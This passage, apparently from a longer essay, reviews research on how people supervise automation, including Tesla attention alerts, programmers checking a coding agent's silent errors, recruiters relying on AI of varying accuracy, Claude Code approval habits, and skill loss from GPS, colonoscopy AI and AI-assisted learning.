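Pipkorn and colleagues note that the NTSB's investigations of this and later crashes found that drivers had kept their hands off the wheel for long stretches. But the Volvo experiment shows that the position of a driver's hands is a poor indication of what he is thinking. Investigators can't tell from a record of when a driver touched the wheel whether he failed to see a truck or saw it and expected the car to brake.

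IIHS said in 2020 that investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash it knew of that involved partial automation. That is a strong reason to take disengagement seriously, but we can't infer from it how dangerous disengagement is per mile, because investigators don't examine the trips on which an inattentive driver arrives safely.

### What attention reminders achieve

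Most cars with partial automation remind drivers to pay attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people responded to these reminders during their first month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot sensed only whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly or using certain controls.

When the car sensed no force on the wheel for a while, it showed an icon, a flashing blue light and an instruction to apply a little force. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

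The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 alerts. They ended 98% of these at the first stage, after about three seconds on average. 72 alerts escalated, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver.

Between the first and fourth weeks, escalated alerts fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. On that measure, drivers became more attentive. But first-stage alerts rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, or about one every three miles. In the ten seconds before and after these alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also looked away more and spent more time on other activities.

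The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something they disliked. Some turned the wheel with a knee. Drivers quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* also describe less deliberate problems. One forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car told the driver to take over. Another found it hard to show that both hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off Autopilot.

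The sensor also annoyed people who were following the rules. In about half of the first-stage alerts with clear enough video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. These false alarms teach drivers that the reminder is about moving the wheel and has little to do with the road.

We can't easily tell whether the reminders made driving safer overall. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, so breaking them up should help, but IIHS points out that short lapses could become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. Every car in the study had reminders, so we don't know how the same people would have behaved without them.

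Cameras that follow the driver's eyes would catch someone who steers with a knee while reading a message. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many cars didn't adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road. But these cameras would have detected no problem in the last seconds before most of the Volvo crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build cars that don't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge.

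### From driving to writing and planning

A programmer who copies code from a chatbot into her own files will probably at least glance at each piece as she pastes it. An agent that edits the files itself removes the copying, much as Level 2 automation removes steering. If driving is a good guide, her checking should drop sharply when she switches to the agent, even if its code is no better than the chatbot's. The evidence for a sharp drop in drivers' attention is too thin to predict this confidently, but a software company could easily test it.

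The Tesla results also suggest that approval buttons may be a poor check on attention. A click shows only that someone responded to a request, just as a nudge shows only that someone moved the wheel. If a company measures how quickly its staff answer an AI agent's requests, the staff may learn to answer faster and read less.

The Volvo crashes suggest that people may leave an AI system's mistakes uncorrected even if they spend more time reading its work. An editor might see an odd date in a report the system drafted and leave it alone because she assumes the system checked it. A general warning that the system makes mistakes may not be enough, since the Volvo drivers had received a fairly specific one.

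But we can't use the 28% crash rate to estimate how many errors she would miss, because the Volvo drivers had about three seconds to act and she can stop to look up the date. Drivers can also recognise a stationary car in the lane, whereas a flawed business plan may show no obvious sign of a problem. These studies varied how much of the driving the car did, but they never asked people to supervise a task they couldn't do themselves.

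## Whether people check AI agents less as the agents become more reliable

Someone who reviews an agent's finished work usually has far more time than the Volvo drivers had, and can test anything that looks doubtful. Reviewers should therefore miss few errors if lack of time explains why people miss them. But if reliable machines make people careless, reviewers should miss a larger share of errors as agents improve.

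Checking less is often reasonable, as with the clerk's $100 expense claims. But people may cut back further than the agent's reliability justifies, or fail to recognise which piece of work needs a closer look.

### Code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check a coding agent's work. They began by interviewing 12 regular AI users. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Some had decided not to check work that mattered little, but others didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

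The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant asked an agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a silent error and one that visibly failed. The order varied between participants, but each person got the same order in both rounds. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three functions had performed.

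The agent put its code straight into the participant's file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs or ask the agent about it. They also had to pass hidden automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functionality. The checks caught visible failures, which a comment also explained, but not silent errors.

In one task, the agent had to work out what each gym member owed. The silent error was that its code ignored refunds. If a member paid $50 and then got $50 back, the total should be zero, but the code would give $50. Anyone who tried that case would see the error, but someone who reran the supplied example might miss it.

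Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results (39%). They corrected 10 of 36 in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The rate also differed greatly between tasks. Nine of 12 people corrected the refund error, but only one of 12 corrected an error in code that merged overlapping gym classes. The code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it also merged back-to-back classes. With different errors, the overall rate could easily have been much higher or lower.

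In 34 of the 43 tasks where people missed the silent error (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The feedback after the first round hardly changed average confidence on tasks with silent errors, which went from 4.17 to 4.09.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who corrected one silent error and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they corrected the error. They gave each rating before they learned how the task had turned out, so they had some sense of when they were checking less carefully. But people who generally rated themselves high were not more thorough than people who rated themselves low.

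More skilled programmers corrected more of the silent errors. Beginners corrected 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the beginners' 17% was two errors out of twelve. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the agent's mistakes. A study of 36 people could miss a small benefit, but the result doesn't support the hope that users will learn to check agents simply by using them.

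### What the programmers checked

Most participants who missed an error had made some effort to find one. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Step | Tasks in which people got this far |
|---|---:|
| Did any check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
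| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

People corrected two more errors by other routes.

The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant said that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that the supplied example didn't include words in different cases, which the code had to handle. When that participant tested such words, the code failed.

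In five tasks, people produced output that showed the error but didn't realise what it meant. They had asked for that output and it was on the screen, so the problem can't have been a failure to look.

Participants also improved in the second round by checking better, not more often. They went beyond the required check in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share in which they recognised the error rose from 31% to 54%.

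This makes checking hard to measure from the outside. Participants spent about 62% of the task without typing when they corrected the silent error, compared with 43% when they missed it. An employer who judged reviewers by their keystrokes might reward those who miss errors. Participants also wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze and watches that recorded their heart rate, but neither measure reliably predicted who would find the error.

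Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so we can't conclude that five more minutes of checking would have been enough to catch the errors they missed.

The experiment differs from ordinary work in ways that could shift the results in either direction. One participant checked less because the tasks felt low-stakes. Real projects can have higher stakes, but they also contain far more code than one short function. The agent was also wrong in four of six tasks, a much worse record than most people would tolerate from an agent they use every day.

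### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make people check the next piece of work more carefully. When a silent error came immediately after a visible failure, participants corrected it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When a correct function came in between, they corrected it in 1 of 11 (9%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that a failure makes people more alert, but that a single success may be enough for the effect to fade.

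They also call the evidence suggestive, since only six people did the 11 tasks. There is another reason for doubt. Participants who encountered the silent error before the visible failure in a round corrected 39% of silent errors. If a failure gives people a temporary boost, their correction rate should return to roughly 39% when the boost wears off, so it's hard to see why it would drop to 9%.

The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The two groups together corrected 13 of 35 errors, but the paper's 40% rate for all silent errors that followed a visible failure implies 14. If the extra correction belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. The result is worth testing again, but it isn't yet strong enough to base workplace design on.

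### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

All the programmers encountered the same number of errors, so their results can't show whether they would have checked a more reliable agent less. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* varied reliability directly, but its AI only gave recommendations.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a job that required mathematics and choose whom to interview. The applications used data from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the candidates' true mathematical ability. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

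Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and their instructions gave them the figure. They learned whether each of their first 12 decisions was correct, and had the AI's help for eight of those. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, after Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who had failed an attention check. The table shows approximate results, adjusted for differences between the recruiters:

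| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the better AI followed it more often and spent about eleven seconds less on each application than those with the AI that was 75% accurate. Dell'Acqua concludes that a good but imperfect AI makes people "fall asleep at the wheel", and that a worse AI can therefore lead to better decisions.

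The evidence for worse decisions is weak. Recruiters with the 75% AI did slightly better on a ten-point score that gave more credit for confident correct answers (p = 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the analysis). But the share of correct decisions was almost the same in both groups, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51 to 0.52).

The recruiters with the 85% AI still spent about as long on each application as people with no AI, and all groups clicked to see more information a similar number of times. The group with the 75% AI stood out because it worked for longer.

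These recruiters might have done better if they had paid less attention. The AI was right 85% of the time and the recruiters who used it only 74%, so they could have gained about eleven percentage points by accepting every recommendation. They overruled the AI in about 26% of cases, although it was wrong in only 15%. The recruiters with the near-perfect AI overruled it about 15% of the time, nearly always wrongly. Parasuraman and Riley would have called this disuse, the opposite of automation bias.

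Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account of the experiment from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong. Recruiters with the 85% AI were correct slightly more often than those without help, though this difference too could be due to chance. Collins asks in the title whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel, and for the 85% AI in this experiment it seems to be.

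The benefit of the 75%-accurate AI came mainly from more experienced recruiters, who were more willing to think for themselves. With the near-perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained less than inexperienced ones, because thinking for themselves could only make the result worse.

The algorithms came from an earlier experiment, published in 2020, in which about 400 software engineers tried to predict people's mathematical ability. A current language model could explain each recommendation and answer questions about it. This might help recruiters notice the model's mistakes, or it might make them easier to persuade when the model is wrong. Repeating the experiment with such a model would be fairly easy, since the applications and correct answers already exist.

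### How a better AI could lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how a better AI could lower accuracy, even if the experiment doesn't show that it did. In the model, a recruiter sees a signal *s* between 0 and 1 from the AI, where a higher number favours the candidate. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. She can decide from the signal alone, or give up *C* to find the right answer with certainty.

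The AI's precision is a number *a*. If half the candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with signal *s* is good is

s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

The recruiter should check when this probability is between *C* and 1 − *C*, because she then has enough doubt to make checking worthwhile. As *a* rises, the AI leaves her with less doubt, so she checks fewer candidates.

With a cost of 0.1, the model gives these results for three values of *a*:

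| Precision *a* | AI alone is right | Recruiter checks | Together they are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 75.0% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |

When the AI's accuracy improves from 75% to 87.5%, the recruiter checks about half as many candidates, and the recruiter and AI together make more mistakes. If the AI improves further, they become more accurate again because there are so few errors left to find.

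The recruiter is acting sensibly in the middle row. After subtracting the cost of her checks, she gets 0.943 per candidate with the 87.5% AI and 0.910 with the 75% AI. Her employer might still object if a bad hire costs the company far more than it costs her, but it could then pay her more for accuracy instead of giving her a worse AI.

The model's weakest assumption is that effort always leads to the right answer. The recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, so their own judgement was often a poor check on an AI that was right 85% of the time.

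### Approval in everyday use

Experiments last an hour or two, but people may use a coding agent every day for months. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can read files in its folder without permission but by default must ask before it changes code or systems, according to *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. Users can give it standing permission for routine tasks. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so approval fatigue has plenty of time to develop.

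Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a security newsletter, gives the approval rate for agents' requests as 93%. That rate could reflect either rubber-stamping or careful review, depending on how many requests deserved a refusal. If 5% of the requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 95%, while a reviewer who refused 7% at random would approve 93%, including nearly all the bad ones.

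Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they let it run with full automatic approval more often, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's request and the point where the agent stops.

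Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest have become longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. If people were responding only to better models, we would expect jumps, so habit, growing trust, product improvements or more ambitious tasks may also have contributed.

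The comparison by experience has a selection problem. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results in mid-February 2026. Someone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users might have preferred automatic approval from the start, so the rise from 20% to 40% doesn't necessarily mean individual users changed that much.

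### Complacency or better supervision

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have switched from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correction. This is plausible, because a manager who approved every sentence an employee wrote would get little done and might learn more by reading the draft.

The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same records less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The share of turns that users interrupt nearly doubles with experience, from 5% to 9%, but experienced users' turns may also contain more work. If a new user's turns have five actions each and an experienced user's have twenty, the new user interrupts once every 100 actions and the experienced user about once every 220.

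New users can also stop the agent by refusing a request. If they later turn on automatic approval, they have to interrupt the agent instead. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore be corrections that people used to make at the approval prompt.

Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them the user provided missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

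Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This supports the idea that people sensibly intervened less as the agent got better, provided that the measure of success didn't count work with unnoticed errors as successful.

When other companies used Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That is a good explanation, but it means people may supervise less because it is inconvenient, even when the work hasn't become any safer.

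Claude Code also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. These questions can make up for some missing supervision, but not for errors the agent doesn't notice.

The number of interventions alone can't show whether people check less, even in a controlled study. In a student project, *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), 160 people registered for exams on a website. For some, the site only checked their choices, while for others it suggested a set of exams or chose the exams itself. The share of people who intervened did not differ significantly, but people made fewer interventions when the site did more. They also finished faster and made fewer errors. Because they had less to fill in, they had less to change, so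 they may have intervened less without being less careful.

Researchers can't tell complacency from better supervision unless they know which errors people missed. Suppose two experienced users each have 1,000 turns with an agent, and it makes a serious mistake in 50 of each user's turns. Both users interrupt 90 turns, but the first stops 40 of the mistakes and the second stops 10. Researchers couldn't tell from the interruption rates that only the first user is supervising well.

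A company could follow the same users as they turn on automatic approval, and have experts check a random sample of the agent's finished work, including work that nobody interrupted. If the users become complacent, they should miss a larger share of the agent's serious errors. If they have found a better way to supervise, that share should stay level or fall, and they should keep closer control over actions that could do lasting damage. The total number of errors alone would be misleading, because a better agent could reduce it even while users got worse at catching the errors that remained.

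### Ways to make checks more useful

Neither the experiment with programmers nor the one with recruiters assigned people to different remedies, so we can still only guess how most proposals would affect people who use agents. But the programmers' results suggest where a remedy could help most.

One proposal is to have people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Dissanayake and colleagues mention this among cognitive forcing functions, which are techniques that make people think about a problem before or while they get help. A programmer who had to write the whole function first would lose the benefit of using an agent, but she could write down two or three difficult cases with their correct results and then run the agent's code on them. This would address the most common failure in the experiment, that people never tested anything relevant. It would help less with the five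 tasks in which people saw the evidence and misread it, although having the correct result written down might help there too.

Of the possible remedies, feedback has come closest to being tested. Participants corrected 28% of silent errors before they saw their results and 51% afterwards. One said that failing a task in the first round made them suspect "a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly. But everyone got feedback, and by then everyone had also had more practice, so the 23-point improvement combines both effects. The effect of feedback alone may be much smaller.

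In ordinary work, reviewers can get this kind of feedback only if someone knows where the errors are, which a company could arrange by planting some. Planted errors would also let the company estimate how often its reviewers catch mistakes. It would need many of them, because a reviewer who finds 8 of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The planted errors would also have to resemble the agent's real ones. Reviewers would look excellent if the company planted only errors like the missing refund, and hopeless if it planted only errors like the merged classes.

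Companies could also have agents ask for approval only for actions that matter. In the Anthropic records of other companies' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only about those would ask once in about 125 actions, and a user might read such rare requests properly. This could greatly reduce approval fatigue, but it wouldn't catch many silent errors. The code that ignored refunds was an ordinary file change that anyone could undo. It would become a serious problem only when the gym billed its members, long after the point when a user would approve or reject the change.

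Dell'Acqua suggests that companies might deliberately use a less accurate AI, or one designed to keep people engaged. In the experiment, recruiters spent about 60% longer on each application with the less accurate AI than with the better one, with no clear gain in correct decisions, so the extra time wasn't worthwhile. Using a less accurate agent that acts for itself would be worse, because some of its extra errors would do harm before anyone could correct them.

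### How the pattern compares with 1993

In the 1993 experiment, people watching gauges caught nearly every fault when that was their only task. The programmers also had only one task at a time, but they missed 61% of the silent errors. Competition for attention, the main explanation in the older research, can't account for most of those misses.

The agent's performance also varied from task to task, and varying reliability had kept people alert in the 1993 experiment. Most of the programmers did keep checking, but whereas people in the 1993 experiment only had to look at gauges, the programmers had to think of a test that would reveal the error.

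The recruiters relied more on an AI that was more accurate, whereas in the 1993 study, a steady program's level of reliability made no significant difference for the gauge watchers. The recruiters had received the AI's accuracy in writing, along with feedback on their early decisions. People may be able to adjust to a system's reliability if someone tells them what it is, but an agent's user rarely gets a figure for the particular task at hand.

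So the 1993 result applies only in part. It may well describe the user who turns on automatic approval and watches videos while the agent works, because something else is competing for her attention, but it doesn't describe a programmer who runs three tests and omits the one that matters. Spotting a stray pointer takes no expertise, but more skilled programmers found more of the silent errors. If people lose that skill by delegating their programming, they could get worse at checking an agent's code even if they remain just as careful.

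## Whether skill loss spreads from navigation to judgement

Programmers who delegate to AI could lose the skill they need to check code, and newcomers who delegate could fail to learn it. Navigation aids are a good case for studying both effects, because many people have relied on them for years and researchers can easily test how well someone finds their way without one.

### Following a route and knowing a place

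Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people find their way through a real environment with a GPS device, a paper map or neither. According to Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, the groups reached their goals about equally well, but the GPS users stopped more often and travelled farther. Afterwards, they were worse than the group without an aid at estimating directions and drawing a map.

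*The Psychologist*, a British magazine, reports three explanations from the researchers: people weren't used to the device, its small screen couldn't always show both their position and their destination, and they tended to stare at it instead of looking around. Most people are used to GPS now, but they may still look around too little. In another experiment, *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, people whose device showed them a route simply followed it. They remembered the scenes along the way less well than people who had a paper map with no route on it.

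All of these people failed to learn a particular place. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked whether years of GPS use also make people worse at learning new places. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in two virtual mazes.

In one maze, eight paths led out from a centre, with mountains, trees and boulders in the distance. Participants collected objects from four paths, then had to find the rest in the four they hadn't visited. They could remember where the paths lay relative to the landmarks, which amounts to forming a mental map, or they could memorise a sequence, such as going straight ahead and then skipping a path.

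Drivers who had used GPS for more hours in their lives relied less on landmarks, noticed fewer of them and drew worse maps of the maze. These correlations were weak, between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS experience accounted for only about 4% to 7% of the differences between drivers on these measures. GPS experience made no detectable difference to how many attempts drivers needed to learn either maze.

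About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on three of eleven measures. The correlation was −0.52 for map drawing and −0.68 for a test of whether people learned from their mistakes when the paths appeared in new combinations. With so few people, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10.

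### Poor navigators may use GPS more

*How is GPS used?* found that people who depend more on GPS also report a poorer sense of direction and more anxiety about finding their way. Relying on GPS may weaken their ability through lack of practice, but people who have always got lost easily also have more reason to use it, so we would see the same correlation even if GPS did no harm.

Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out. Drivers' lifetime hours of GPS use were unrelated to their ratings of their own sense of direction (r = 0.07), so heavy users apparently hadn't turned to GPS because they thought they were bad navigators. However, these ratings were also unrelated to performance in the eight-path maze, and in the other maze people who rated themselves higher learned faster but did worse on the test that followed. Some drivers may therefore have had a poor spatial memory without knowing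 it, and used GPS more because their trips went better with it.

Miola and colleagues combined the results of 18 studies. GPS use had an average correlation of −0.18 with knowledge of the environment and −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction. Its correlation with success at finding one's way was 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

These averages combine correlational studies with experiments. All five correlational studies found that people who usually used GPS more, or spent more time looking at the aid, knew less about an environment. Six experiments gave some people GPS and others a different aid or none. Two found that the GPS users learned less, two found that they did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. We would expect this difference between the correlational studies and the experiments if poor navigators choose to use GPS more.

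Most of the experiments were also too short to detect a gradual loss. One exception was an experiment by Fajnerová and colleagues (2018), which compared people who had used GPS for three months with people who had no aid. It found no difference between the groups in how well they estimated directions or found their way, but Miola and colleagues rated the study's risk of bias as high.

### A map, a skill or a habit

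A driver who follows GPS through a new town may never form a mental map of it. This does little harm, since she can still learn the town by driving without GPS. Losing the skill of forming such maps would be worse, because she would then struggle to learn a town even when she tried. She might also keep the skill but lose the habit of using it.

The maze results fit the idea that heavy GPS users lost a habit somewhat better than the idea that they lost a skill, because they learned the mazes as quickly as other drivers but relied less on landmarks. Among the 17 drivers who used a mental map from the start, those with more GPS experience noticed fewer landmarks, but no other measure was clearly related to GPS experience. A group of 17 is too small to rule out a loss of skill. Researchers could test for one by telling everyone to use the landmarks and seeing whether heavy users still do worse.

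A reviewer who has got out of the habit of checking an AI's work may only need a reminder, while one who has lost the skill needs retraining.

### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

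The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas they found per examination hardly changed, but these are rare, so the study could have missed a real decline.

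All four centres introduced AI, so the researchers had no comparison group, and anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would mean fewer adenomas, and more often male, which would mean more. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

A heavier workload is harder to rule out. The study included 795 examinations from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, of which 648 were done without AI and 734 with it. If the same doctors were doing about 74% more examinations, they may have missed adenomas because they were tired or in a hurry.

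Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for nearly 28 years on average. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors might shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole lining of the bowel. They called this shift "skill reallocation". If it happened, patients may have benefited in ways that the adenoma count doesn't measure.

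Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried in another letter. They cited an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less while examining the bowel, and suggested that the doctors were waiting for the system to mark something. A doctor used to waiting might also search less carefully on days without AI, so her patients would not benefit from the skill she still had.

Not everyone in the field expects skill loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls their result a reassuring sign for this kind of AI. In a reply to the letters, the Polish researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for proper trials. Existing trials had found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average, but the researchers pointed out that part of this gain would come from a weaker comparison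 group if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it.

### What pilots have to practise

The reply also cites *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. But pilots regularly have to practise and pass tests in a simulator, where they do some of the flying by hand, so airlines don't rely on them to notice the decline themselves. A programmer can use an AI agent for years without anyone testing whether she can still program.

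Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule similar practice without AI and measure how well doctors perform with and without it. Hospitals could probably do this fairly cheaply, since they already have the patients and equipment. But practice mainly maintains the skills being practised. An hour of looking for growths without AI may do little for a doctor's ability to notice when the AI has marked the wrong thing, so she would need to practise that too.

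### People who learn with AI from the start

The endoscopists had decades of experience before they used AI. Newcomers may never acquire the skill, which Ke and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling" in a paper on medical education. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something similar with 52 programmers who already knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code.

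The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them had access to an AI assistant that could write all of the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, or about 15% of the total (the paper gives 17%), and hadn't been significantly faster at the tasks.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

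| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

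The people who had the AI write everything learned much less than those who asked about concepts, and finished only a few minutes sooner. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in Trio to begin with.

The experiment also gave people little reason to learn. They were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could, and the quiz followed straight away. A programmer who expected to use Trio for the next year might ask more questions, or learn it gradually from later mistakes. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people who use a chatbot at least have to think about what to ask, but they didn't test one.

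### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments on reasoning. They gave some participants an AI assistant that already had the answer to each problem, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. The other participants never had the assistant. Anyone could skip a problem without a penalty. The table shows the results on the last three problems:

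| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group / others) | Skipped (AI group / others) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers, so more of the weaker participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, they used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

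The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, too short a time for people to forget how to add fractions. The people without AI had just worked through eleven similar problems, while many of those with AI had only copied the answers. So the gap may reflect the benefit of practice rather than damage from AI. Missing that practice would still matter over a year of schoolwork. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to teach reduced the harm.

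The effect on persistence is more surprising, because copying an answer shouldn't make the next problem harder. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. Reviewers who are used to instant answers may also be less willing to spend an hour checking one. But nobody in these experiments earned more for a correct answer, which made it easy to give up.

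In the second experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly for direct answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had the AI but said they ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Both groups worked without AI, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true of those who asked for hints, so we can't conclude from their higher score that hints are safe.

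Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's emails and performance reviews, but the improvement disappeared when they went back to writing alone. This shows that people learned little from the AI's help, but it doesn't show that they became worse writers.

### When it is harmless to lose a skill

An endoscopist may lose a skill she once had, and a new programmer may never learn a skill in the first place. But people also give up skills because they no longer need them. Few drivers today could start a car with a crank handle, and this does no harm. Van de Sande and colleagues argue similarly that doctors can safely hand over parts of their work if hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. They compare this to relying on calculators and autopilots.

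The crank handle is an easy case because a driver knows at once when the starter motor fails. The usual reply to the argument is that many AI errors are less obvious, and finding them takes the same skill as doing the work. For example, someone who multiplies 48 by 52 on a calculator and presses an extra key may get 24,960. She will notice the mistake only if she knows the answer should be about 2,500.

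But she doesn't need long multiplication for that, only a rough sense of size. So a person may be able to give up part of a skill and keep the part she needs for checking. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz around this distinction. They left out questions on writing code because programmers can easily fix small mistakes with AI or a web search. Instead, they tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand the concepts behind it.

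The AI group was furthest behind on finding errors, which counts against the idea that people will keep the part of the skill they need. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned this by running into more errors and fixing them. If so, people may have to write some code to become good at checking it, even if they never write code at work. The previous experiment on silent errors is consistent with this, since more skilled programmers corrected more of them. But people might also learn to check code by practising on examples with known errors, which Shen and Tamkin's experiment didn't test.

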